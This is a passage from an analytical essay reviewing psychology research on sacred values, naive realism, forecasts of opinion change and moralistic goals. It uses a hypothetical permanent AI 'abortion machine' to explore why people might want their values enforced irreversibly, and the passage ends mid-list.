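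Participants were angriest when Robert thought for a long time and then chose the hospital's other needs, rating their outrage at 5.71. Outrage was only 1.51 when he saved Johnny without hesitation, but it rose to 3.43 when he saved him after long thought, even though the outcome for Johnny was the same. In the tragic version, long thought reduced outrage, which averaged 3.18 if Robert found the decision hard and 4.37 if he found it easy.

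Kovacheff and colleagues point out that the researchers assumed a child's life was sacred to the participants without checking whether it was. This is fair, but the pattern is hard to explain if participants cared only about the outcome. They evidently thought a decent man shouldn't need time to choose between a child and a million dollars. By the same reasoning, a person with a sacred value might distrust a judge who weighed whether to grant exceptions, and might prefer a machine that never considered any.

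Whether the abortion machine would involve a taboo or a tragic trade-off depends on how it is described. The question "Is it worth $10 billion to protect every unborn child?" presents a taboo trade-off. "May we take away people's freedom to govern themselves in order to protect every unborn child?" presents a tragic one, at least to anyone who also considers self-government sacred. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a violation of their sacred values once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic trade-off. A survey could therefore find quite different levels of support for permanent enforcement depending on which of two accurate descriptions of the same system it used.

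### Money and apologies in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

Tetlock's participants had no personal stake in the decision about Johnny's liver. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) put taboo trade-offs to people who might lose their homes or their hope of returning to them. The researchers built experiments into surveys of 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

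Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer, but only some ruled them out absolutely. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46% said that the Jewish people must never give up part of the Land of Israel, no matter how great the benefit. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel, and about 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

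Each participant then read one version of a peace deal, which the researchers assigned at random. A third read about a painful compromise in return for peace. Another third read the same deal with an extra benefit for their own side, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the enemy. Three of the six experiments used these offers:

| Participants | Basic deal | Extra benefit | Symbolic concession |
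|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Two states, but Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Two states, with Israel giving up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
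| Refugees | Two states, but Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Among students and settlers who were not absolutists, the extra benefit made the deal less objectionable, as an economist would expect. Absolutists in all three groups reported more anger and disgust, and more support for violent opposition, when the deal included the benefit than when it didn't. Some versions offered a life free from war or terrorism instead of money, and these backfired too. *What's bad is easy* notes that Tetlock's research typically concerns requests to express something like freedom in dollars, but absolutists in the conflict seem to have resented any inducement.

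The offer of money increased the settlers' opposition, so the offer itself must have offended them, much as a bribe would. Infinite value can't explain this increase, because if the Land of Israel were worth infinitely more than money to them, another billion dollars should have made no difference.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students, and halved the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, they reduced intense support for violence to about a quarter of its previous level. The concessions didn't make participants more confident that the deal would bring peace or a Palestinian state. They seem to have worked because the other side was also giving up something sacred.

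The deals were hypothetical, and participants reported feelings and expectations rather than taking any action. The published graphs plot answers relative to the average, so they show that money increased support for violence among absolutists but not how common that support was. Nobody appears to have repeated the surveys exactly. Atran reports similar results from Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians in a summary published by the Library of Social Science (2016), but all the evidence comes from the same circle of researchers.

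If the pattern holds more widely, the makers of the abortion machine could not buy their opponents' consent. An offer of generous compensation for living under a permanent ban might well make the neighbour angrier. Conceding something the makers themselves held sacred might work better, although a machine that enforces all of one side's values leaves little to concede.

### How absolute the values are

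Baron and Leshner suspected that people claim absolute values partly because they haven't thought of exceptions. Leshner asked 50 students in interviews whether each of 13 situations was acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, students called 57% of the situations unacceptable whatever the benefit. For a company dumping its trash in a local river, 90% gave this answer. It is hard to take literally, since it would rule out dumping a single load to save a thousand lives.

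She then asked them to think of benefits that might justify the action. They could do so for about half of the values they had called absolute, yet they changed only about 10% of those answers. The result was clearer in a later experiment, in which some participants had to think of exceptions to half of the items on a list. The share of those items they treated as absolute fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other items hardly changed.

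Small probabilities had a larger effect. In another experiment, 49 people imagined being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. It might bring benefits, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, or do harm, such as killing one in a million of those who ate it or driving a wild plant to extinction. Participants sometimes said that they would accept the wheat only if there was no harm, which Baron and Leshner counted as a protected value. In these cases, participants still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it about 8% of the time.

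Those people were weighing the risk, which they could not do if they held an infinite value. If an outcome is infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it is infinitely bad, and no harvest could justify it. Participants might have treated one in ten million as zero, so Baron and Leshner ran another experiment that also varied the amount of harm. People with protected values responded to the amount about as much as people without them, although they supposedly don't care about quantity.

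Participants also coped surprisingly well when two protected values clashed. They were asked to imagine being president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or civil rights enforcement. In 66% of cases, they thought that sacrificing either one would not be immoral. But in 23% of cases they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither programme involved a protected value. This wishful thinking could matter for enforcement, because a person who believes that sacred values never conflict may not notice that the machine has downsides.

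Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", but "weakly held" overstates their results. Most of the absolute answers did not change when people were asked for counterexamples. When a separate group could choose from a list of qualifications and exceptions, they still said in 38% of their answers that they could imagine no situation in which the action was acceptable. The values were certainly less absolute than people said at first, but a person can place a finite worth on a value and still refuse any trade they are likely to be offered.

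Responsibility seems to soften absolute values as well. Baron (2003) describes an experiment in which some people imagined answering an opinion survey and others imagined being the government official solely responsible for the decision. Those who imagined being the official were significantly more willing to make trade-offs. He gives no figures and had not published the experiment separately, so it deserves only modest weight. It is still relevant because anyone who could switch on the abortion machine would be in the official's position, and might worry more about the harm it would do than they would when filling in a questionnaire. However, an official usually has to answer to the people harmed, while the owner of a machine that nobody can switch off would not.

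Researchers who work in conflict zones doubt that sacred values are mostly talk. Ginges and colleagues, responding partly to the charge that such values are merely "pseudosacred", objected that the evidence for it came mainly from North American students considering unrealistic scenarios. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod similarly contrast research on self-recruited American students with their own random surveys of people caught up in the conflict, supplemented by interviews with leaders. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran later found that Palestinians who regarded the central issues as sacred were harder for others to influence.

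Laboratory experimenters usually can't bring about the outcomes they ask people to choose between, such as handing over East Jerusalem, as Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) observe in *The price of your soul*. But field researchers couldn't either, and the peace deals they proposed were as hypothetical as the wheat in Baron and Leshner's study. Some fighters do die for sacred values, which is the strongest evidence of sincerity, but Ginges and Atran say that those moved to violence by sacred causes are usually a small segment of the population. Brain-imaging studies of people who say they would die for such values have the same limitation, because their samples consisted of people selected for extreme ideology, according to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026).

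The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Ginges and colleagues say that sacred values do not have infinite value, and their results show that absolutists soften when the enemy gives something up. Baron and Leshner did not test how participants would respond if a hostile government offered them cash for a holy city. A settler could refuse every payment from the United States and still accept a one-in-ten-million risk to the land to keep his children safe. Whether people treat a value as sacred may depend heavily on who is asking for the sacrifice and whether it looks like a sale.

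### Infinite weight and the choice to enforce

Suppose, however, that someone's value really is infinite. An example invented for this report can test whether she would then have to want permanent enforcement.

Let *p* be the chance that her value is violated without the machine, and *q* the chance that it is violated with the machine. There are several reasons why *q* might not be zero. The system could malfunction, its makers could have misunderstood the value, or a rival could tamper with it before it was finished, and afterwards nobody would be able to correct it. Let *W* stand for how bad a violation would be, and *C* for all the other costs of enforcement, such as surveillance and lost freedom, measured on the same scale. Her expected loss is *pW* without the machine and *qW* + *C* with it. The machine is the better choice only if

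(*p* − *q*) × *W* > *C*.

If *C* is 50, the calculation could turn out like this:

| *W* | *p* | *q* | Loss without machine | Loss with machine | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 90 | 110 | No machine |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 300 | 250 | Machine |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 300 | 400 | No machine |

In the first two rows, the machine reduces the chance of a violation by the same amount, and she accepts it only if her value weighs more than 500. In the third row, the machine makes a violation more likely, so giving the value more weight strengthens the case against the machine.

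Now let *W* be infinite. Both losses become infinite, so she can't compare them by subtraction. The natural alternative is to choose whichever option has the lower chance of a violation and to consider other losses only if there is a tie. *C* then no longer affects the comparison, but *p* and *q* still do. She should accept the machine if *q* is 0.20, however oppressive it is, and refuse it if *q* is 0.35, even if *C* is zero. A sacred value is therefore not enough to decide the choice, because she also needs a view about whether the machine would work.

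Infinite weight makes that view very important. If the machine reduced the chance of a violation from 0.300000 to 0.299999, a difference of one in a million, she would have to accept the permanent surveillance of everyone on Earth. Few people would probably accept that, since Baron and Leshner's participants readily relaxed their absolute values when the risks became small.

Indifference to quantity has an equally odd implication. Suppose women would attempt ten million abortions and the machine would miss one in a million. It would then miss about ten, and the chance that it would miss at least one is above 99.99%. If one abortion were as bad as ten million, the machine would have achieved almost nothing. But the woman would surely regard a reduction from ten million abortions to ten as a triumph. In that case the number matters to her, and her value is not absolute in Baron's sense.

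The distinction between acts and omissions also raises the standard the machine has to meet. If she thinks a violation her machine causes is twice as bad as one she fails to prevent, *q* has to be less than half of *p*. If *p* is 0.30, *q* has to be below 0.15, so 0.20 is no longer good enough.

She may also have more than one sacred value. If she considers self-government sacred, the machine is certain to violate a sacred value, and an infinite loss takes the place of *C*, which had dropped out of the comparison. She then faces a tragic trade-off between two sacred values, and she can't use the arithmetic to decide which should win. Baron and Leshner's participants usually managed to choose in such cases, but their answers don't show which value she would choose.

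All of this assumes that she estimates *p* and *q* realistically. People with protected values tend to deny that painful trade-offs are necessary, so she may well convince herself that her own machine is safe. Her neighbour could be just as confident about the rival machine, and each might be sure that the other's would go wrong.

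## Naive realism and the expectation that one's own views will last

The woman and her neighbour each think the other has made a terrible mistake about abortion, and each needs some explanation of how a sane adult could make it. In 1996 the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward set out the assumptions that usually supply one. They called this outlook naive realism, the assumption that one sees the world as it is, so that informed and fair-minded people will agree. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *Belief in a Favorable Future*, restate its three tenets, which come to roughly this:

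- I see things as they are.
- Other rational people will see them the same way.
- Anyone who still disagrees with me is uninformed, irrational or biased.

How she responds to her neighbour depends on which of the last tenet's explanations she accepts. If she thinks he is uninformed, she can lend him a book. If she thinks he is irrational or biased, the book won't help, and she may consider stopping him instead of persuading him.

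Naive realism overlaps with moral conviction, but moral conviction belongs to a single attitude, while naive realism is a general assumption about one's own judgment and need not involve morality. People can be naive realists about mobile phones, for example. Moral absolutism differs from both because it is a belief about morality itself, namely that moral rules are fixed and hold for everyone in all circumstances. An absolutist who believes that there is one true answer about abortion, but that she may be wrong about what it is, has a strong reason to refuse a machine that nobody can correct. A naive realist who has never thought about whether moral rules are universal lacks that reason.

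Naive realism and moral conviction probably often occur together, since Morgan and Skitka found that people tend to see their moral convictions as objectively true.

### Exaggerating the other side

Naive realists tend to overestimate disagreement in political disputes, even though they think the facts are obvious. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) recruited 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students from campus groups at Stanford in 1989. The students read about six women who had decided to have an abortion, for reasons that ranged from rape or fear of a genetic disease to a casual affair or a career. They rated their sympathy for each woman, then guessed how typical students on both sides would answer.

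Pro-choice students felt more sympathy than pro-life students, by 2.0 points on the scale, but they had assumed a gap of 3.3 points, and the pro-life students had assumed 3.7. Both sides underestimated how much sympathy pro-life students felt.

In a follow-up, 66 strongly pro-choice and 22 strongly pro-life psychology students predicted what would happen if the courts restricted abortion. Among the pro-life students, 82% agreed that more women would die from illegal abortions. The pro-choice students guessed that 25% of the pro-life students would agree, and the pro-life students guessed 41%. The students didn't exaggerate the gap between the two sides on every question. The sides were 45 percentage points apart on whether most unwanted babies would find adoptive parents, and both expected a slightly smaller gap.

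The second study concerned the death of Michael Griffith, a young black man hit by a car in New York in 1986 while running from a group of white men. Liberals and conservatives read about the case and judged a series of disputed statements about it. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores favoured the victim, they were 9 points apart. Each side expected a gap of about 36 points. The other students, including fellow conservatives, expected the average conservative to be less favourable to Griffith than any of the 20 conservatives actually was. A group of 16 political moderates expected a gap of 41 points, so hostility to an opponent can't be the only cause of the error. People seem to have an exaggerated idea of what partisans are like.

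These were small groups at one liberal university, and some students may have pictured an extreme activist when the researchers meant an average one. Later work covered more disputes. *Extremism, Power, and the Imagined Basis of Social Conflict* describes surveys of opposing sides on criminal justice, budget cuts and which books belong in the Western canon, and Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) tested the same hypothesis on affirmative action. Ross, the theory's author, co-wrote both the 1995 and the 2003 papers, so the research was not entirely independent of him.

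Psychologists call this exaggeration false polarization, and it could make permanent enforcement look like self-defence. MacAskill's worry about leaving one's values unprotected is far more pressing to a man who believes his opponents don't care whether women die. The neighbour could want his machine mainly to stop hers, even though most people on her side share at least some of his fears. However, the students only estimated opinions, and nobody asked them what they would do to keep the other side out of power.

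### Seeing bias everywhere else

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Ross gave the name "bias blind spot" in 2002 to people's habit of detecting bias in others while missing it in themselves. The Stanford studies had already produced a good example. Robinson and colleagues asked students how far politics had influenced their own judgments and those of each side, on a seven-point scale:

| Students giving the rating | Influence on self | Influence on own side | Influence on other side |
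|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice, on abortion | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Pro-life, on abortion | 2.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Liberal, on the Griffith case | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Conservative, on the Griffith case | 3.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

The students on both sides of the abortion debate readily admitted that something other than evidence had shaped their views. They preferred to call it "general philosophical beliefs", which they rated at 5.8 and 5.6.

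They also thought that their own allies were biased. Someone like this might not trust her own movement to run the abortion machine any more than she trusts parliament, and could prefer a system fixed on her personal judgment to one that answered to a committee of people who agree with her. The blind spot also weakens the most obvious argument for an off switch, that the person who chose the values may have been wrong. Still, people who rated their own bias at 3.8 or 4.2 out of seven were admitting to a fair amount of it.

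### Expecting others to come round

If a view is plainly correct, opponents should gradually come to see that. Rogers and colleagues found that people do expect opinion to move their way, and call this the belief in a favourable future. In their first study, 254 Americans gave their views on nine topics and predicted what others would think in the future, usually in 20 years. On abortion, 81% predicted a future that matched their own preference. For Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, 75% did the same, which suggests the belief extends beyond moral matters.

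Among people who wanted abortion to be easier to obtain, 91% expected future opinion to favour their side, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder to obtain. The neighbour is therefore more likely than the woman to believe that he can simply wait. These answers predate the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, which may have shaken his confidence.

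The abortion question, at least in its published short form, could mean either "Which side will be larger?" or "Which side will grow?" A second study separated the two by asking 602 people what share of their fellow participants supported Donald Trump and what share would support him a year later. His supporters estimated 49% and predicted 57%, while his opponents estimated 37% and predicted 29%. People's forecasts still favoured their own side when they could earn an extra dollar for accuracy.

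Another experiment tested whether a feeling of objectivity produces this confidence. Half of the 277 participants wrote about why a sensible person might share their preference for Apple or Android phones, and the rest wrote about why a sensible person might prefer the other. The first group rated the choice as more objective, and 85% of them expected their system to be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70% of the second group. This fits the theory, but thinking about the rival phone's strengths could by itself have lowered the second group's forecasts. The result also may not apply to moral issues such as abortion.

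The pattern also appears outside the United States. In China, Japan, Britain and the Netherlands together, 62% of people expected most of their compatriots to share their political leaning in 20 years, though the effect was not statistically reliable among the Dutch.

### Expecting to stay the same

An owner who relies on a machine that never changes also assumes that she will keep agreeing with it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. In their study of values, they recruited 2,717 adults through the website of a French television programme. Participants rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to answer in ten years.

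The researchers compared how much change 30-year-olds predicted by age 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered since age 30, and did the same for each age. People remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. The difference shrank with age but remained among the oldest participants, and it was larger for values than for personality or for tastes, such as those in music and food.

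Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out two weaknesses in this design. The first is that nobody followed the same people over time. The 40-year-olds might have exaggerated how much they had changed, in which case the 30-year-olds were right to predict little change. Quoidbach's team compared its personality results with a separate American study that tested people twice, about ten years apart, and concluded that memories were accurate and predictions were not. But that study used a different questionnaire, and the team did no similar check for values.

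The second weakness is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a man rates tradition at 5 and thinks he is equally likely to end up at 3 or 7. His best single guess is 5, so the researchers record that he expects no change, although he is sure he will move by two points. Berreby reported a similar criticism at the time from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who said that someone who can't predict any specific change may still expect plenty of change overall.

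Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, avoided the problem by asking students directly how much their values had changed or would change over ten years. On a seven-point scale, British students averaged 5.10 for the past and 3.83 for the future, while Chinese students in Macau averaged 4.68 and 4.67. So uncertainty about direction can't explain the British result, but the illusion doesn't appear to be universal either. The British students were about 22 on average, so they were looking back to age 12 and may well have been right to expect less change over the next ten years. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) reports a related finding on personality. Young adults said they had become more open to experience and expected to stay that way, which is roughly what long-term research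 finds.

Better evidence comes from studies that measure the same people more than once. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On measures of personality, values and knowledge, participants changed considerably more than they had predicted. They also changed more than they later remembered, which counts against the idea that memory exaggerates change.

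Most of the error in students' predictions came from changes for the worse. In the first study, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores dropped by about 12. The same pattern appeared for values, where Molouki and colleagues usually treated caring less about a value as a decline. If the woman is like these students, she can imagine becoming more devoted to her cause but has trouble imagining losing interest in it.

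Some of the measured change is probably noise. A person may circle 6 today and 7 next week without having changed her mind. A prediction made in the same sitting as the first answer contains much less of this random variation, so the gap between predicted and actual change is likely to be smaller than these studies report.

Polls can miss individual change. If the woman and her neighbour swapped positions on abortion, national support would stay the same. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) made this point in a dispute over life satisfaction. Two other researchers had looked mainly at averages and concluded that most Americans either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach's team looked at individuals in the same data and found that people had expected too little change.

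None of this research followed a specific moral conviction. The values questionnaires ask about broad aims such as security and tradition, and a person could come to care more about tradition without changing their view on abortion. Luke and Westberg (2022), in *Perceptions of Attitudinal Change*, apply the idea to political attitudes, but as part of an argument about why societies polarize. The newest study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026), found that people consistently underestimated change in personality traits, but did so for only 14% to 36% of measures of self and identity, depending on how the researchers counted change. Since people tend to regard their moral convictions as part of who they are, they may predict changes in those convictions better than changes in traits such as extraversion.

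### Whether certainty makes permanence attractive

If the woman is certain that she will never change her mind and that everyone else will eventually agree with her, permanence seems to have no downside, because she expects that nobody will ever want the off switch. People do seem willing to commit themselves based on their current preferences. In a small experiment by Quoidbach and colleagues, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. Jarrett observed that the comparison is not quite fair, because the second group knew how their band's later albums had turned out. The prices were also hypothetical.

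But if everyone is going to agree, she also gains nothing from making the machine permanent. If she expects opposition to abortion to become universal in 20 years, the machine would prevent abortions until then and be unnecessary afterwards. A version that switched itself off after 20 years would serve her just as well and would be much safer if she was wrong. Confidence that others will eventually agree can justify temporary enforcement at most, and it might make her too complacent to seek even that.

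There is some behavioural evidence that people become complacent when they think they are winning. Rogers and colleagues worked with the Democratic Governors Association to email 660,542 addresses on its fundraising list during the 2014 race for governor of Florida. Half the messages cited a poll in which the Democrat was ahead, and half cited one in which he was behind. The messages that showed him ahead produced 145 donations worth $2,954.50, while those that showed him behind produced 196 worth $4,413. The difference is statistically solid for the number of donations, but less so for the money. The study also concerns an election a few months away, and expecting to win an election is different from expecting the whole country to change its mind. Donating also costs money, so someone who could stop abortion by pressing a button might do it however optimistic she was.

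Permanence becomes attractive to someone who is confident in her own judgment but not in other people's. The third tenet of naive realism gives her grounds for distrusting theirs. If her opponents are biased, they may never change their minds, and their children may inherit the bias. She might also expect public opinion to move her way without the law following. Rogers and colleagues found that, among people who expected opinion to move their way, 96% expected the law to follow on marijuana and same-sex marriage, but only 57% did on government surveillance and military spending.

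The very common belief that people are becoming less moral would add to her pessimism. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions about whether morality was changing that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, a majority said that it had declined. Polls from 59 other countries gave much the same result. People attributed the decline both to individuals becoming less moral as they aged and to younger generations being less moral than those they replaced. But when pollsters asked people how honest and kind those around them were at the time, the answers did not get worse over the decades, so Mastroianni and Gilbert call the decline an illusion.

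A woman who thinks each generation is worse than the last has a strong reason to keep the off switch away from the next generation. But the surveys mostly concerned everyday decency, and people who saw a general decline also recognised progress on particular issues; 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved. She could easily think young people are ruder and more selfish than they used to be but are moving towards her view on abortion. The questions were also about the past, and someone who believes morality has declined might still expect it to recover.

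The students in the study by Molouki and colleagues mostly expected to improve, whereas Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants thought other people got worse with age. Nobody has shown that the same people hold both beliefs, but someone who did would probably want to bind everyone except herself, and an institution that only its founders can change would suit her.

None of the studies described here varied whether a moral rule was permanent or open to revision, so the link between these expectations and support for permanence is an inference. An experiment could ask all participants where they think opinion is heading, then offer half of them a ban that a later majority could repeal and the other half a ban that nobody could repeal. If the reasoning above is right, the permanent ban should appeal most to people who are sure of their own view and expect others to move away from it. Judging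 by the 2017 forecasts, more people on the woman's side of the abortion debate fit this description than on her neighbour's.

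## From "this is wrong" to "others must not do it"

Someone who is sure that abortion is wrong, and that her opponents are too biased to see it, still has to decide what to do about them. She can do nothing beyond disapproving, try to change their minds, vote for a law that sends doctors to prison for performing abortions, or switch on the machine and make abortion impossible. People use the word "ban" for both a law and physical prevention, but a doctor can choose to break a law and take the consequences, and a jury can choose to acquit him, while the machine would remove both choices.

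Many people who disapprove of something don't want it banned outright. *How moral philosophy can explain political polarization*, from the business school Esade, cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which only about one in three pro-life Americans wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases. Many of the others presumably want a law with exceptions, so they still accept some compulsion. An AI could apply those exceptions, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks abortion is wrong yet believes the decision belongs to the pregnant woman.

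### Goals for other people's behaviour

Baron sorts people's goals by whether each goal concerns the person's own behaviour or somebody else's, and whether it depends on what other people want.

| | For your own behaviour | For other people's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on other people's goals | Altruistic | Moral |
| Independent of other people's goals | Self-interested | Moralistic |

A smoker who wants to quit for the sake of his own lungs has a self-interested goal. If he smokes outside because his wife hates the smell, his goal is altruistic. If he wants their guests to smoke outside for her sake too, his goal is moral in Baron's sense. If he thinks smoking is shameful and wants everyone to stop, including contented smokers who live alone, his goal is moralistic, which means it is about other people's behaviour and he holds it regardless of what they want.

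Baron is a utilitarian, who judges decisions by how well they serve everyone's goals overall, and his labels reflect this. Few people would call their own goals moralistic. His examples of moralistic goals include hostility to drug use and enforcing one religion against others. A goal that frustrates some people, as the abolition of slavery frustrated slave owners, can still count as moral if it serves what other people want and not just the campaigner's own wishes about how everyone should behave.

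The woman would call her goal moral because she wants to protect unborn children. Her neighbour would call it moralistic because he doesn't think an early foetus wants anything. They disagree about whose goals count, which Baron's table doesn't resolve.

Baron adds that moralistic goals concern other people's voluntary behaviour, in that "we want them to want to choose it". This condition matters a great deal for permanent enforcement. For example, someone who wants gay people to resist their desires has a moralistic goal, but someone who merely wants round-the-clock supervision to keep the boys at a boarding school from having sex with each other does not.

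By this definition, the abortion machine might disappoint a moralist, because women would still want abortions and the moralist would think no better of them for being unable to get one. But if the woman mainly cares about children's lives, prevention gives her what she wants, whatever anyone else thinks. The machine should therefore appeal more to people who want to prevent an outcome than to people who want others to be good. A moralist might prefer an AI that changed people's desires, although it is unclear whether a choice engineered by an AI would still be voluntary.

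Baron doesn't apply the condition consistently. His experiments measure support for government bans, which are coercive, and his later paper *Cognitive biases in moral judgments that affect political behavior* describes moralistic values as ones that people "are willing to impose on others". His results therefore suggest how often people would compel others, but not whether they would be content if others obeyed without changing their minds.

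Baron also has a theory of how moralistic goals begin. For example, a man considers having himself cloned and decides he doesn't want it. He then concludes that anyone who does want it must be confused and in need of protection. This is close to naive realism, since he explains the disagreement by finding fault with the other person. Baron thinks such goals often rest on a mistake about what other people actually want, and that people might give up some of these goals if they noticed the mistake.

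Self-interest may also lead people to demand that others follow their values, because a religious person can practise her faith more easily among neighbours who share it. Baron thinks this demand is more like a tough negotiating position than a high moral principle. It is also limited, because someone who wants like-minded neighbours gains little from making people on other continents or in the distant future conform.

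According to Baron, moralistic goals should show up most in elections and opinion polls. One vote or survey answer hardly affects the person's own life, so people can use it to express a view about how others should live.

### Banning what almost everyone wants

To find out whether people would knowingly impose their values, Baron asked about practices such as these:

- Testing a foetus for genes linked to intelligence and aborting it if its expected IQ is below average.
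- Cloning an athletic champion or a brilliant scientist.
- Altering an embryo's genes to give it a higher IQ.
- Giving ordinary children a drug without side effects to improve their school work.

In 40% of their answers, respondents said the government should allow the practice. In 32% they said it should sometimes be allowed, with safeguards, and in 28% they said it should never be allowed, "no matter how great the need". Baron then asked them to suppose that allowing it would have better consequences than banning it. Finally, he asked them to suppose that almost everyone in the nation also wanted it allowed.

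| Supposition | Allow | Ban | Cannot imagine this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing it has better consequences | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| Almost everyone in the nation also wants it allowed | 72% | 22% | 6% |

The wishes of the whole nation made no visible difference, since 20% of answers favoured a ban before Baron mentioned them and 22% did afterwards. The better consequences may not have changed many minds either. The 28% of answers that originally said "never" equal the final 22% for a ban plus the 6% from people who couldn't imagine the situation. These are totals, so individuals could have switched in both directions, but most people who started with an absolute answer seem to have kept it. This counts somewhat against the view that such values are weakly held.

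The 22% is a share of answers, so it doesn't mean that 22% of people would impose a ban on an unwilling nation. A few respondents may have given most of those answers. Some may also have chosen "ban" because they doubted the premise. Someone who thinks cloning is bound to end badly, for example, may not believe what she was asked to suppose, although Baron let respondents say they couldn't imagine it. The ban was also an ordinary law that the nation could later repeal.

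A second experiment tested whether people who impose their values think they are helping the other person. Baron described acts that would benefit whoever performed them. In one, a young widow has a child by cloning her dying husband. In another, a man in his fifties clones himself to produce an embryo whose cells will protect him from Alzheimer's disease. Respondents said whether the act should ever be allowed, and whether stopping it would be good or bad on the whole for the person who wanted to do it.

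| Act | Answers that ruled it out absolutely | "Stopping it is bad for the person", all answers | "Stopping it is bad for the person", absolute answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mother gives her child a drug to improve school performance | 40% | 51% | 20% |
| A single woman clones herself | 59% | 42% | 10% |
| A widow clones her husband | 50% | 51% | 16% |
| A man clones himself to avoid Alzheimer's disease | 40% | 61% | 15% |

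In most of the absolute answers, respondents thought the person would be better off if somebody stopped them, even when that person was a man trying to avoid dementia. Baron calls this belief overkill. People don't like their beliefs to conflict, so someone who finds cloning repugnant also comes to believe that it harms the person who does it. Respondents accepted that stopping the person would do them real harm in only 10% to 20% of the absolute answers.

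Those percentages rest on very few answers. Baron took both experiments from a manuscript he had not published, and he gives no sample size for either. But the proportions in the second exactly match what 114 respondents would produce. If that was the sample size, each of the figures from 10% to 20% represents seven to nine answers. These answers show that some people will knowingly impose a value at another person's expense, but there are too few of them to show how common this is.

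In a related experiment by Baron, 91 people advised a health insurer on which of two treatments to cover. One cured 50 of every 100 patients and did no harm. The other cured 80 but gave 20 of the 100 a different, equally serious illness, so it left 40 people sick instead of 50. The analysis included only answers from people who had correctly said which treatment left fewer sick. Even when they read that every member of the insurance plan wanted the second treatment, their average answer leaned slightly towards the first, by 0.19 on a scale with a maximum of 1.5. Some participants were therefore prepared to overrule a unanimous membership on insurance coverage, a subject few people probably feel strongly about.

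Support for overruling people was lower when the issue was national advantage. In another experiment, two countries had to share a burden such as a peacekeeping force, and respondents read that almost everyone had voted for a plan that did not favour their own country. Respondents still chose the plan that favoured their country 4% of the time when their own government was deciding and the burden had been shared fairly so far, and 12% of the time when an international agency was deciding and their country had already done more than its share.

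In most of their answers, respondents in these experiments deferred to what other people wanted. But they were unlikely to have campaigned against any of the practices, and the woman has probably thought much harder about abortion than they had about cloning, so her conviction would presumably be harder to change.

### Exporting moral values

In *On the "Exporting" of Morality*, Peterson, Smith and colleagues (2009) studied a milder way of acting on one's values, which they call moral exporting. It means actively promoting one's moral beliefs to others, including through the law. They think people do this partly to feel more certain. A person who believes in a single moral truth is unsettled when others disagree, and each convert slightly reduces the disagreement.

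Their first study used data from 3,429 Christians who took part in the General Social Survey, a large American interview survey, in 1988 or 2006. Exporting meant saying they had encouraged someone to accept Jesus Christ as their saviour. Absolutism meant disagreeing that right and wrong are usually a matter of "many shades of gray".

Conservatives were more likely than liberals to have tried to convert someone. After controlling for income, education and similar differences, each step to the right on a seven-point political scale multiplied the odds by 1.21, so the odds for extreme conservatives were about three times those for extreme liberals. Strength of religious affiliation made a bigger difference, with odds more than four times as high for people with a strong affiliation as for those whose affiliation was not very strong. Absolutism also predicted trying to convert someone, but explained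 only about 15% of the link with conservatism.

The second study used purpose-made scales and 544 students at the University of Utah. The students first wrote down what morality meant to them. They then rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements were about:

- Explaining their values to people who don't share them, to convince them that the values are worth living by.
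- Explaining to people in places with different values how much better life would be if they adopted these.
- Supporting organisations that promote the values.
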